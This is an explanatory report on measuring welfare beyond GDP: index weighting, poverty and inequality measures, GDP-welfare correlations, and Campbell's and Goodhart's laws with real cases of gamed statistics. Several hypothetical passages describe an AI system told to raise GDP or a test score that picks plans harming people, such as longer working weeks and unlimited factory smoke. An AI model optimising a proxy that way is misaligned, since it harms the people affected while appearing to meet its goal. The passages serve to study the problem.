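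The HDI uses equal weights, which the expert group calls transparent but "essentially arbitrary". How much each part counts also depends on its scale, and the choice of minimum life expectancy alone can double the value the index places on an extra year of life. The choice of maximum matters in another UNDP index, which reduces a country's HDI for its carbon emissions and use of materials. UNDP sets the top of both scales at the highest figures on record, which come from Qatar, and notes that the ranking of countries is sensitive to this choice.

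UNDP could instead consult experts or the public to choose the weights. This makes the value judgements explicit, but the answers depend on who takes part and how the organisers word the questions. A published weight of 0.3 for education doesn't show who was missing or how evenly the participants were divided.

The remaining approach is to infer the weights from the preferences of the people the index describes. In a 2014 study that the IMF article summarises, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues did this by asking people to vote between pairs of imaginary national policies. Each pair traded some of 136 aspects of well-being against others. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power got the highest weight, which the researchers set at 1. People's health and financial security came to almost three-quarters of that. Long lives and average income, two of the three things in the HDI, got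 no more than 0.54.

These weights are less arbitrary than UNDP's, but they come from choices between hypothetical policies, and people may choose differently when the sacrifice is real. An average weight can also hide deep disagreement, as when half the voters would give up a great deal for cleaner government and the other half would give up nothing. The researchers hope to reduce this problem by letting weights vary with age, education and how well off people are.

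### Who is behind the average

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, an index made from national averages would not show whether the same people are poor, ill and unschooled. The Alkire-Foster method instead counts how many things each person lacks, and treats people as poor if their total reaches a threshold.

A simple poverty index might cover four people and four necessities: enough food, schooling, clean water and electricity. Each necessity has a weight of 25 percent, and a person counts as poor if the weights of the necessities they lack add up to 50 percent or more.

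| Person | Lacks | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nothing | 0% | No |
| Ben | Electricity | 25% | No |
| Carla | Electricity, clean water | 50% | Yes |
| David | All four | 100% | Yes |

Two of the four people are poor, or 50 percent. The average score among the poor is 75 percent. The measure is the product of these percentages, 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Because the method multiplies the share of poor people by their average score, the measure falls to 0.3125 if David gets electricity, even if he stays poor and the share doesn't change. The method also separates cases that look the same on a dashboard. Suppose each of four people in one village lacks a different necessity, while in another village one person lacks all four and the other three lack nothing. A dashboard shows 25 percent going without each item in both villages, but the Alkire-Foster measure is 0 in the first and 0.25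 in the second.

But the threshold gives a maximiser a reason to help Carla before David, who is much worse off. Bringing clean water to Carla takes her below 50 percent, so her whole score drops out of the measure, which falls to 0.25. That is twice the improvement from connecting David to electricity. Connecting Ben doesn't change the measure, because he was never counted.

UNDP's global Multidimensional Poverty Index adds up a household's weighted deprivations on ten indicators and counts the household as poor if its score is at least one-third. The death of a child in the past five years has a weight of one-sixth, as does undernourishment. Each of the six indicators of living standards has a weight of one-eighteenth. Consider a household that has lost a child, has no electricity, cooks with wood and owns a telephone but nothing else on UNDP's list of assets. If it has no other deprivations,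 its score is exactly one-third, and UNDP counts it as poor. If it acquired a cheap radio, it would have two items on the list and no longer be deprived in assets. UNDP would then class it as vulnerable instead of poor, and its score would no longer count towards the index.

Another way to take account of distribution is to lower an average when people's shares of it are unequal. The IMF article compares a society where everyone's well-being is 50 out of 100 with one where half the people are at 10 and half at 90. Both average 50. UNDP's Inequality-adjusted HDI uses a measure devised by the economist Anthony Atkinson:

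inequality = 1 − (geometric mean ÷ arithmetic mean)

In the unequal society, the geometric mean is the square root of 10 × 90, which is 30. Inequality is therefore 1 − 30/50, or 0.4, and reducing the average of 50 by 40 percent gives 30. A small gain for someone at 10 now raises the result nine times as much as the same gain for someone at 90, so a maximiser has a strong reason to help the worst off first.

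Deciding how strong that reason should be also means choosing a weight. Atkinson's formula includes a number for how much a society dislikes inequality. Setting it to 0 leaves the unequal society at 50, UNDP's choice of 1 gives 30, and 2 gives 18. UNDP applies the adjustment separately to health, education and income, and in Nepal in 2023 it lowered the HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. Because the data on the three come from different sources, the adjusted index cannot show whether the people with the least schooling also die youngest. The Multidimensional Poverty Index can show such overlaps because all its data on a household come from the same survey.

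### One number or many

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks it is a mistake to search for a single number at all. In *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers*, Alexandrova (2022) discusses the Wellby, or well-being-adjusted life year, which the UK Treasury had endorsed. It is based on subjective well-being, people's own reports of how satisfied they are with life or how they feel. Researchers ask people to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and analysts look for the policies that produce the most satisfaction over time at the lowest cost. Supporters argue that people consider everything they care about when they answer, so the ratings already contain the right weights.

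Alexandrova doubts that anyone performs such a calculation when answering a survey, but her main objection would hold even if they did. She imagines a town deciding whether to pay for a public library that would leave residents better informed but in worse mental health. An expert could offer to settle the matter by estimating the library's effect in Wellbys, but a resident who reports a satisfaction of 7 has not said how much an informed public matters compared with mental health. Alexandrova wants the town to look at several indicators and, where they conflict, to argue about which matters more. She thinks a single number hides the conflict and makes the experts' judgements harder to challenge.

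Wellby supporters reply that large samples reduce the problems with individual ratings and that imperfect evidence is better than none. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP argues more generally for a single number, although its members could not agree on which one to recommend. When some indicators improve and others get worse, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. Officials can also pick whichever of its figures makes them look good, as the IMF article points out. Alexandrova fears that an index buries value judgements, but the expert group thinks that having to choose weights makes those judgements more explicit.

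The HDI's history supports Alexandrova on this last point. UNDP had been publishing the formula for two decades when Ravallion complained that it had never discussed the trade-offs, which anyone could have calculated from the formula. A composite score can also hide a country's strengths and weaknesses. UNDP introduced a Nature Relationship Index in 2026. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on it and those with very high human development average 0.61, although the two groups have different strengths.

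But Alexandrova's solution depends on people debating the trade-offs. A town council can look at a dashboard, disagree about the library and vote. If the council tells an AI system to improve the dashboard and leaves it to act, the system must decide how much mental health to give up for a better-informed public. It could make only changes that worsen no indicator, but with the 31 indicators that the expert group proposes, few large policies would qualify. Otherwise it has to use its own weights, which the council may not know. Publishing the weights at least lets residents work out what they imply and object, as Ravallion did with the HDI.

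## Whether measured and unmeasured welfare move together

GDP leaves out most unpaid work and nearly everything about people's health, but this would matter less if the missing things usually improved when GDP rose. GDP could then serve as a proxy for unmeasured welfare, meaning everything that makes people's lives better or worse but isn't counted in the statistic being used. Economists have tested this by comparing rich countries with poor ones and by following single countries over decades. The comparisons between countries mostly support using GDP as a proxy. The results over time are more mixed and depend heavily on how researchers value things that have no price.

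### Putting long lives and leisure into one figure

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine a person who must spend a whole life in some country without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, long-lived or dead at 40. They ask how far his consumption would have to fall in the United States before a random American life was no better for him than a random life in, say, France. If the answer is a fall to 92 percent, then France's welfare is 92 percent of the American level. A simple version of their formula is:

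lifetime welfare = life expectancy × (value of being alive + ln consumption + value of free time − penalty for inequality)

As in the HDI, the logarithm makes each extra dollar count for less, so a country gets less welfare from the same total consumption when it is shared unequally. Jones and Klenow had to choose a constant for the value of being alive, and they set it so that the rest of a 40-year-old American's life is worth $6 million, in line with earlier research on the value of life.

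In 2005 French income per person was 67 percent of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60 percent. But the French lived almost three years longer and shared their consumption more equally. They also worked 535 hours a year per person, counting children and pensioners, while Americans worked 877. Including these differences raises French welfare to 92 percent of the American level.

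Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, the correlation between welfare and GDP per person was 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Yet the median gap between a country's welfare and its income was about 35 percent. The correlation was still high because the richest country in the sample had more than 64 times the income of the poorest, and a 35 percent gap is small compared with that difference.

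Jones and Klenow then used rougher data to cover 152 countries. The correlation was still 0.96, but some of the gaps were much larger:

| 2007 (United States = 100) | Income | Welfare | Life expectancy | Hours worked per person | Share of income consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 77.8 | 836 | 85% |
| France | 70 | 92 | 80.8 | 613 | 78% |
| Singapore | 117 | 57 | 80.4 | 1,251 | 43% |
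| Botswana | 25 | 4 | 52.1 | 859 | 48% |

Singapore had a higher income than the United States but little more than half the welfare. Its people worked long hours, and much of what they produced went into investment instead of consumption. Both are ways to raise GDP. The investment may allow more consumption later, in which case the table understates how well off Singaporeans will eventually be.

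Botswana's income per person grew by 6.3 percent a year between 1980 and 2007, one of the fastest rates in the world. Over the same years AIDS helped cut life expectancy from 60.5 years to 52.1, and welfare grew by only 2.9 percent a year.

The high correlations somewhat overstate how well GDP tracks welfare. Consumption makes up most of GDP in most countries and is also the base of the welfare measure, so the two would almost have to correlate when one country consumes fifty times as much as another. The welfare measure also leaves out illness, crime, pollution and political freedom. Like the HDI, it puts a lower value on a year of life in a poor country. By Jones and Klenow's main method, American welfare is 106 times Malawi's, but the ratio rises to 796 when they value the years of life that Malawians lose at the American rate.

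### Income and basic needs

The development economist Lant Pritchett thinks his profession has lost interest in growth and should regain it. In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, Pritchett and Lewis (2022) compared GDP per person mostly with physical conditions, so that consumption was not counted on both sides. They started with 22 groups of indicators from the Legatum Prosperity Index, a large international collection of statistics. They then combined the 14 groups most closely correlated with one another across countries, including nutrition, sanitation, survival and schooling, into an index of "basics".

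GDP per person accounted for 81 percent of the variation in this index across 167 countries. No country with an average income of about $2,000 or less scored above 42 out of 100, and none with $27,000 or more scored below 74. Pritchett and Lewis conclude that a high GDP is in practice both necessary and sufficient for meeting basic needs.

They also stress-tested their result by building 100,000 alternative indexes, each with one randomly weighted indicator from each of seven areas of life. In the worst case, GDP still accounted for 33 percent of the variation in the index. That index put about three-quarters of its weight on acute malnutrition in children and exposure to fine particles in the air, a weighting hardly anyone would choose.

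This is good evidence that poor countries need growth, but it covers only part of welfare. Eight groups of indicators did not qualify as basics, including mental health, air pollution and greenhouse gas emissions. GDP accounted for a median of only 15 percent of the variation in these groups, and emissions rose steadily as countries got richer. Pritchett and Lewis chose the basics by how closely the indicators moved together. This is a sensible way to identify basic needs but a poor way to find aspects of welfare that growth might not improve, because indicators that didn't move with the others were likely to be left out of the index.

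The link between GDP and basic well-being also weakens as countries get richer. Where average income is around $6,450, a country with 10 percent more GDP tends to score about 4.6 percent higher on basic well-being. At $27,010, the difference is 2 percent. Devpolicy's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* (2022) accepts that further growth in countries such as Australia or the United States is unlikely to improve basic well-being much.

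The main exception is Equatorial Guinea, which has a high GDP but low basics. Pritchett and Lewis treat it as an obvious special case, because its income came from oil and a corrupt government kept the gains for a very few people. But another of Pritchett's papers, *National Development Delivers*, gives a reason to take the exception more seriously. It finds that a productive economy, a capable administration and a responsive state together account for nearly all the differences between countries on a broad index of 58 non-economic indicators. Countries have usually acquired all three together, so some of the apparent effect of GDP may be due to the other two.

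### An early attempt to follow welfare over time

Nordhaus and Tobin (1972), in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, answered critics who doubted that the American economy had been growing in any meaningful sense. Their Measure of Economic Welfare (MEW) starts from household spending, subtracts what people buy only because they have to, such as commuting, and adds the value of free time and unpaid work. It also subtracts an amount for the unpleasantness of city life, estimated from the extra pay that people seemed to need to live in crowded places. Sharpe (1999), in *A Survey of Indicators of Economic and Social Well-being*, writes that Nordhaus and Tobin wanted to find out whether the trend in GDP per person could stand in for the trend in welfare.

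They compared their measure with net national product, a close relative of GDP that subtracts the wear on buildings and equipment:

| Per person (1929 = 100) | 1929 | 1935 | 1945 | 1947 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net national product | 100 | 78 | 155 | 132 | 188 |
| MEW, preferred version | 100 | 101 | 114 | 133 | 143 |
| MEW, if an hour of free time or housework had become no more valuable | 100 | 98 | 105 | 121 | 119 |
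| MEW, if both had improved as fast as paid work | 100 | 105 | 141 | 169 | 226 |

In Nordhaus and Tobin's preferred estimate, welfare grew by about 1.1 percent a year between 1929 and 1965, while net product grew by 1.7 percent. They concluded that the official accounts exaggerated growth but that the growth was real.

Over shorter periods the two measures could move in opposite directions. From 1945 to 1947 net product per person fell by 15 percent and welfare rose by 16 percent, mainly because the government stopped buying weapons. From 1929 to 1935 net product fell by 22 percent while welfare hardly changed. The second result is much less convincing, because the measure counted unemployed people's idle time as valuable leisure.

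The last two rows of the table differ only in the assumption about how much an hour of free time or housework had improved since 1929. If radios, cars and washing machines improved those hours as much as machines improved an hour of factory work, welfare grew faster than output. If they made no difference, welfare grew by only 19 percent in 36 years. Free time made up about half of the total in 1965, so this assumption could determine whether GDP overstated or understated the growth of welfare.

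### The Genuine Progress Indicator

A later measure, the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), produced a gloomier result. Members of the American group Redefining Progress presented their measure in The Atlantic Monthly in 1995. The GPI also starts with household consumption but adjusts it for inequality and makes many more deductions, including for crime, pollution, lost wetlands and the depletion of oil and minerals.

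*Beyond GDP* (Kubiszewski, Costanza and colleagues, 2013) combined estimates of the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) for 17 countries with a little over half the world's people. It found that global GPI per person peaked in 1978 and then declined slightly, while GDP per person kept rising. GPI rose almost linearly with GDP up to about $7,000 per person, then tended to fall as GDP rose further. In China, GPI levelled off after 1997 as pollution and inequality grew along with the economy.

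The global figure is rough because the national studies behind it used different methods, covered different years and included no African country. When China entered the sample in 1970, average GPI per person dropped from $10,794 to $4,364 in a single year. Kubiszewski and colleagues corrected for such jumps by assuming that the sample's GPI differed from the world's by the same proportion as its GDP did, which is a strong assumption in a study of how GPI and GDP differ.

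The economist Eric Neumayer made a more serious objection in 2000, that the decline in measures like the GPI might come from two accounting choices. One was to assume that the cost of replacing a barrel of oil with renewable energy would rise 3 percent a year. Over 50 years, this assumption more than quadruples the deduction for oil, even if the country pumps the same amount every year. The cost of solar power has fallen steeply since 2000.

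The other choice was to deduct each year's environmental damage again in every later year. Suppose a country does $1 billion of lasting damage every year. If accountants deduct each year's damage only once, the deduction is always $1 billion. If they also deduct all the earlier damage again every year, the deduction reaches $50 billion in the fiftieth year, and the indicator may well fall even though the country is doing no more damage per year than before. Neumayer found that without such assumptions the growing gap between GDP and welfare largely disappeared.

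Kubiszewski and colleagues defend the running total because people today have permanently lost what nature used to provide. They think the right charge is what earlier generations would have had to pay to keep it intact. This works well for wetlands, since a marsh that farmers drained in 1950 was still not filtering water in 2000, but it works badly for carbon dioxide. Estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon usually include its future harm, so charging again each year counts the same harm many times.

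Neumayer's objection explains only part of the GPI's slow growth. Rising inequality also held the GPI down in the United States and China, and an extra dollar does matter less to someone who is already rich. But the GPI leaves out longer lives, and including them makes a large difference. Jones and Klenow, who count longevity but not pollution, found that American welfare grew by 3.1 percent a year between 1984 and 2006, one percentage point faster than income. The GPI was flat over much the same period. Whether American welfare kept up with GDP in those decades depends on how one weighs longer lives against environmental damage.

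Some of the confusion comes from combining present and future welfare in one measure. A falling GPI may mean that people are living worse now, or that they are living well but leaving later generations worse off. Barrington-Leigh and Escande (2017) reviewed 82 measures of progress in *Measuring progress and well-being* and recommended keeping long-term environmental indicators separate from measures of how people are living today.

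### The Easterlin paradox

Researchers can avoid some of these choices by asking people how they feel. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones. Yet Americans as a whole reported being no happier in 1970 than in the late 1940s, although average incomes had grown a great deal. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. A common explanation is that people judge their income against other people's. A pay rise then makes someone happier partly because others did not get one, and that part of the effect disappears when everybody gets one.

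Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that each doubling of income went with roughly the same increase in satisfaction, however rich the country already was. They also found that satisfaction had tended to rise in countries that grew. This was true even in Japan, a famous case of growth without happiness, once they allowed for several changes in the survey questions. The United States remained an exception. Easterlin replied that satisfaction rises in booms and falls in recessions, but that its link with growth disappears over ten years or more.

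The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If satisfaction rises by the same amount with each doubling of income, that rise takes 35 years in a rich country growing at 2 percent a year. A change that slow is easy to miss in imperfect surveys. The same relationship means that an extra $1,000 raises the satisfaction of someone earning $1,000 about 35 times as much as that of someone earning $50,000, although it adds the same amount to GDP in both cases.

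### The American economy in late 2026

In the latest American figures, the economy is growing while employees' share of income is falling. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported the government's revised estimate of GDP growth. The 4.3 percent is an annual rate, equivalent to about 1.1 percent over the three months. International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, reported that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDP counted by adding up incomes) in the same quarter. The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half.

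These figures do not show that workers became poorer. If their share fell from 50.5 to 49.6 percent while total income grew by 3 percent, their total pay would still rise by 1.2 percent. Many households also receive dividends and pensions. "Gross" income includes the money businesses need to replace worn-out equipment. Computer chips go out of date in a few years, so a boom in data centres can lower workers' share without making the owners richer.

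Growth of 4.3 percent also does not show that people were living better. Part of it was business investment in AI, which adds to GDP immediately but to consumption only later, if the investment pays off. Neither figure covers health, free time or safety.

The figures do give reason to question how far the old correlations will hold. Pritchett and Lewis explain their result partly by noting that inequality within countries changes slowly, while average incomes differ enormously between countries. When inequality changes slowly, growth usually reaches most people. If AI moves a large part of national income from pay to profits, GDP could grow quickly while many households get little of the gain. One quarter's data is not enough to tell whether this shift has begun.

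### Why a high correlation does not make a good target

Imagine five countries, and suppose that somebody could score everything GDP leaves out on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Country | GDP per person | Unmeasured welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 30 |
| B | $20,000 | 45 |
| C | $30,000 | 50 |
| D | $40,000 | 65 |
| E | $50,000 | 70 |

The correlation is 0.99, and on average each extra $1,000 goes with one more point of unmeasured welfare. Country C concludes that GDP is an excellent proxy and tells an AI system to raise it. The system has time for one of three plans:

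| Plan | Change in GDP per person | Change in unmeasured welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Better schools and clinics | +$2,000 | +3 |
| A reliable electricity supply | +$4,000 | +3 |
| A six-day working week and no limits on factory smoke | +$6,000 | −8 |

The system picks the third plan because it adds most to GDP. From the correlation, the government expects unmeasured welfare to rise by 6 points, to 56, but it falls to 42. The rise in GDP is real, and nobody has falsified any figures.

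The five countries had become rich through plans like the first two. Governments had perhaps considered something like the third and dropped it because voters would have removed them from office. The correlation covers only the ways of getting rich that people had used, not the ones they had rejected or never thought of. An AI system that searches for the largest gain in GDP will consider those too, and it has no reason to prefer the familiar ones.

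The government could not detect the problem afterwards from the correlation either, because it is still 0.89 across the five countries with country C at its new position. Jones and Klenow's figures have the same weakness on a larger scale. A correlation of 0.98 across countries whose incomes differ 64-fold helps distinguish a poor country like Malawi from a rich one like France. It is little help to a government choosing between two plans that would each change GDP by a few percent, because the typical gap between income and welfare is many times larger than that.

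GDP would be a suitable target only if the plans that raise it most, among all those the AI system could find and carry out, were also good for people, or if somebody ruled out the ones that were not. The first condition has often roughly held in poor countries. Most countries could not get rich without workers who were fed, healthy and able to read, which may be partly why GDP rose as more basic needs were met. Equatorial Guinea could get rich without such a workforce because pumping oil takes few workers. AI systems that do the work themselves could make this possible in many more countries.

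## What happens to a statistic when people are rewarded for moving it

In the imaginary country C, the reported rise in GDP was real, yet people became worse off. Researchers have studied what happened when real governments rewarded police officers, hospital managers and provincial officials for moving statistics. Some of those rewarded falsified the figures, and some neglected whatever the figures left out. But a few targets achieved most of what the governments wanted.

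### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell, who developed methods for evaluating social programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which he said held at least for the United States. The first is that using an indicator to make decisions puts pressure on people to corrupt the figure. The second is that it distorts the activity the figure measures. Later writers call the two together Campbell's law. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

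One of Campbell's examples was Chicago, which took elaborate precautions to keep its elections honest and very few to protect its census. Yet people trusted the census figures more than the vote counts, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, but politicians had hardly used the census until recently, so few people had a reason to tamper with it.

Some cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that officers solved. Officers could inflate it by not writing down a complaint until they had solved the case. The pressure to raise the rate also corrupted the courts. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which the police could then count as solved. He believed that many of these confessions were false.

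### Three ways for a target to fail

Leaving the complaints unrecorded is falsification, because the figure no longer matches the events it is supposed to count. An inspector can discover this by comparing the record with what happened.

A target can also draw effort away from work that nobody measures. When one employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The placement count was accurate, so an inspector could have found the damage only by asking about the people who were still unemployed.

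In other cases the proxy stops tracking the goal. Schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores were real, but only a different test could have shown how much the pupils had learned. The contractors argued that their contract defined the goal as higher scores on the final test.

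More accurate records do not prevent the last two problems. Early in the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese armies published unbelievably high estimates of enemy deaths. The American military then switched to counting only bodies left on the battlefield, which were easier to verify, and began judging units by that count. Producing bodies to count became a goal in itself, and Campbell argued that this pressure contributed to the massacre of civilians at My Lai.

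### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, saw a statistical relationship break down even though nobody was cheating to hit a target. In the 1960s, British economists had found a fairly stable relationship between the money supply, national income and interest rates. When interest rates rose, people moved savings from low-interest bank accounts into assets such as government bonds, so the amount of money in the banks grew more slowly.

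In 1971 the authorities abolished their limits on bank lending and planned to control the money supply mainly through interest rates. But the same reform encouraged banks to compete for deposits. When interest rates rose, banks paid savers more, so savers had less reason to withdraw their money. Broad money, which includes most bank deposits, grew by more than 20 percent a year in 1972 and 1973.

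Goodhart (1975) remarked in *Problems of Monetary Management* that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law. Banks reported their deposits accurately, but the old statistical relationship had depended on how they behaved under the old rules.

Many people know Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997. Goodhart's own version is weaker because it describes only a tendency. The difference matters because some measures have remained useful after governments made them targets.

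### Why a stronger reward can do more harm

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them. A simple version of their multitask model has a teacher who spends *m* hours a week preparing pupils for a test and *u* hours teaching them to write and argue. The school can measure only the results of the test preparation, and it pays her a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of improvement. She chooses her hours to make this total as large as possible:

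*b* × *m* + (12*m* − *m*²/2) + (12*u* − *u*²/2) − (*m* + *u*)²/2

The first term is her bonus. The two brackets are the satisfaction she gets from each kind of work, which grows more slowly the more of it she does. The last term is her tiredness, which depends on her total hours, so time spent on the test makes the other work more tiring. Her best choice is *m* = 4 + 2*b*/3 and *u* = 4 − *b*/3. Suppose also that neither skill is much use to pupils without the other, so their total benefit is *m* × *u*.

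| Bonus | Hours on the test | Hours on writing | Total hours | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A bonus of 3 helps the pupils, because the teacher works longer and still spends three hours on writing. Each increase above 3 makes them worse off, although she works harder and the test results keep improving. A school that looked only at test results would conclude that the largest bonus worked best.

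The answer assumes that one kind of work cannot fully replace the other, and that preparing for the test tires the teacher for her other work. If the first assumption were false, so that the benefit was *m* + *u*, every increase in the bonus would help. If the second were false, she would spend as long on writing as before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that where both hold, an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if some of the work is easy to measure. The employer could also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

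The teacher spends time on writing only because she finds it satisfying. Without the two brackets, she would drop writing completely for any bonus, however small, and so would an AI system whose only objective was the test score.

### Crime in Washington, DC

As a presidential candidate in 1968, Richard Nixon proposed making Washington a national laboratory for fighting crime. The city then hired many more police officers, put up brighter street lights and expanded drug treatment. Jerry Wilson, who became police chief in August 1969, reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their districts. The city's count of offences in the FBI's Crime Index fell from 30,999 in the first half of 1970 to 25,876 in the first half of 1971.

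At the time, the index included a theft only if the goods were worth at least $50, and the police decided what they were worth. Patrick Collins, a reporter for the Washington Daily News, found thefts that officers had valued at about $49 although insurers had paid some of the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that valuing missing property had always been inexact.

Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, reasoned that if officers had always made such errors, the pattern should not have changed when Wilson took over. They compared the monthly numbers of thefts above and below $50. For years the two had risen and fallen together. In the two years before Wilson's appointment, each additional large theft went with about 1.2 additional small ones. Afterwards the figure was 0.3, which was not statistically significant. Inflation should have pushed more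 thefts over the $50 line, as it did in other large cities and in Washington until 1969, but the share of Washington's thefts over the line dropped sharply in 1970.

The police offered another explanation. Local stations had been writing many of the pettiest thefts in separate complaint books, and after Wilson abolished these books, more small thefts reached the official statistics. Seidman and Couzens tested this by leaving out thefts of less than $5 and found almost the same pattern.

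An accounting firm later audited 440 reports of thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65. It found 74 errors, of which 64 made the crime look less serious and nine made it look more serious. Honest mistakes would probably not have been so one-sided. The audit covered almost none of the period before Wilson, so it could not show whether he had made the problem worse.

Some of the fall in crime may still have been real. Thefts of $50 or more account for only about 31 percent of the drop between the first halves of 1970 and 1971. Seidman and Couzens found signs that officers had also downgraded burglaries, to a lesser extent, but could not tell whether officers had downgraded robberies. A robbery is harder to downgrade because the victim was there and may object. Seidman and Couzens concluded that false recording explained at least part of the decline.

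In 1973 the FBI began counting thefts of any value in its crime index, so police no longer gained by recording a $52 theft as a $49 one. Seidman and Couzens noted that the new index also gave the theft of a 15-cent candy bar the same weight as a murder. Police could still leave crimes out of their records. The Washington Post had found that officers filed no written report on almost 40 percent of calls about major crimes.

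### Limits on accidental deaths in China

The $50 line made small changes to a record unusually valuable. China's government created a similar line in 2004, when it gave each province limits on deaths from various kinds of accident. Officials in a province that exceeded a limit risked losing their chance of promotion.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang examined the results in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). If a province has a limit of 100 deaths, whether it ends the year with 98 or 102 depends a lot on luck. Honest figures should therefore fall just above the limits about as often as just below them. Fisman and Wang found that, in every category of accident, reported deaths often fell just below the limit and much less often just above it. Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they can hardly control accidents precisely enough to produce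 that pattern.

Reported deaths fell further in provinces that extended safety incentives to city officials. The incentives may have saved lives, or they may have led more officials to hide deaths. The reported figures alone cannot show how much each contributed. Hospital or burial records could help if the same officials did not control them.

### Cleaner water at the measuring station

In its plan for 2006 to 2010, China's central government required a 10 percent cut in national discharges of water pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in water. Local officials who missed their targets could lose their chance of promotion. The central government runs the monitoring stations on the country's main rivers, which makes their readings harder for local officials to falsify.

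Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, compared river pollution at provincial borders with pollution inside provinces. Provinces had often put dirty factories near their downstream borders, where the neighbours suffered most of the harm. In 2005, average COD was 10.5 milligrams per litre at border stations and 7.0 at stations inside provinces. The new rules held officials responsible for pollution that flowed into the next province, so border stations should have improved most. Across 499 stations, they found that COD fell by about 4 milligrams per litre more at the borders than elsewhere between 2004 and 2010. It fell fastest at borders where the Communist Party secretaries on both sides were 60 or younger, and so could still hope for promotion.

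The targets did not cover petroleum, lead, mercury or phenol, although Kahn and colleagues describe them as more harmful to health than COD. Unlike COD, none of these four fell significantly faster at the borders than elsewhere. This fits the multitask model, but it doesn't prove that officials neglected these pollutants in order to reduce COD. Average petroleum levels across all the stations fell by more than half over the same years.

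Kahn and colleagues also seem to misinterpret one comparison. Dissolved oxygen rose more at the borders, which they count as a deterioration. But aquatic life needs dissolved oxygen, and organic pollution uses it up, so the rise was probably another benefit of lower COD.

A monitoring station detects only the pollution that flows down to it. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) compared factories just upstream of 161 stations with factories just downstream. Hydrologists had chosen most of the sites before the readings affected anyone's career, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. In polluting industries, the upstream factories emitted at least 57 percent less COD (chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution). They were also at least 24 percent less productive, because they had to spend money on equipment that cleaned their waste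 water but produced nothing to sell.

The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, when the central government began linking promotions to water readings. It was small and statistically insignificant where the local party secretary was too old to expect promotion. It was largest around automatic stations, which send their results straight to the central government. This last result complicates the case for better records, because officials who could not easily tamper with the readings made factories clean up more but still concentrated on the factories that affected the readings.

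The policy still did a lot of good. Average readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial COD emissions fell by 27.6 percent between 2000 and 2007, according to He and colleagues. Emissions could not have fallen that far if officials had merely faked the readings. But the same cut could probably have cost less if officials had chosen factories by the cost of reducing their pollution rather than by which side of a monitoring station they were on.

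Strict rules in one place can also move pollution to another. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) found that regulation along the Yangtze pushed polluting businesses upstream, where their waste harmed more people on its way to the sea.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000, patients in England waited an average of 244 days for a hip replacement, according to the Office of Health Economics (2016). That year the government announced that by March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for non-emergency hospital treatment. It then lowered the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs.

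Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt this system. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in the two countries. It estimated that the targets cut the average English wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten patients did not exceed, by 55 days.

These figures measure the difference between the countries, and much of that difference arose because waits in Scotland grew. The estimate of 55 days is therefore right only if English waits would otherwise have grown in the same way. Propper and colleagues think they would have, because waits developed similarly in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no such system. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) separately compared England with Wales and also found that the English targets shortened waits.

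Propper and colleagues then checked whether meeting the target had harmed patients in other ways. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 percent compared with Scotland, which suggests hospitals did not meet the target by treating fewer patients. Lengths of stay and emergency admissions did not change relative to Scotland, so there was no sign that hospitals were discharging people too early or turning away emergencies. Death rates did not rise, and some measures of quality improved. Patients near the front of the queue waited about a day longer than they otherwise would have.

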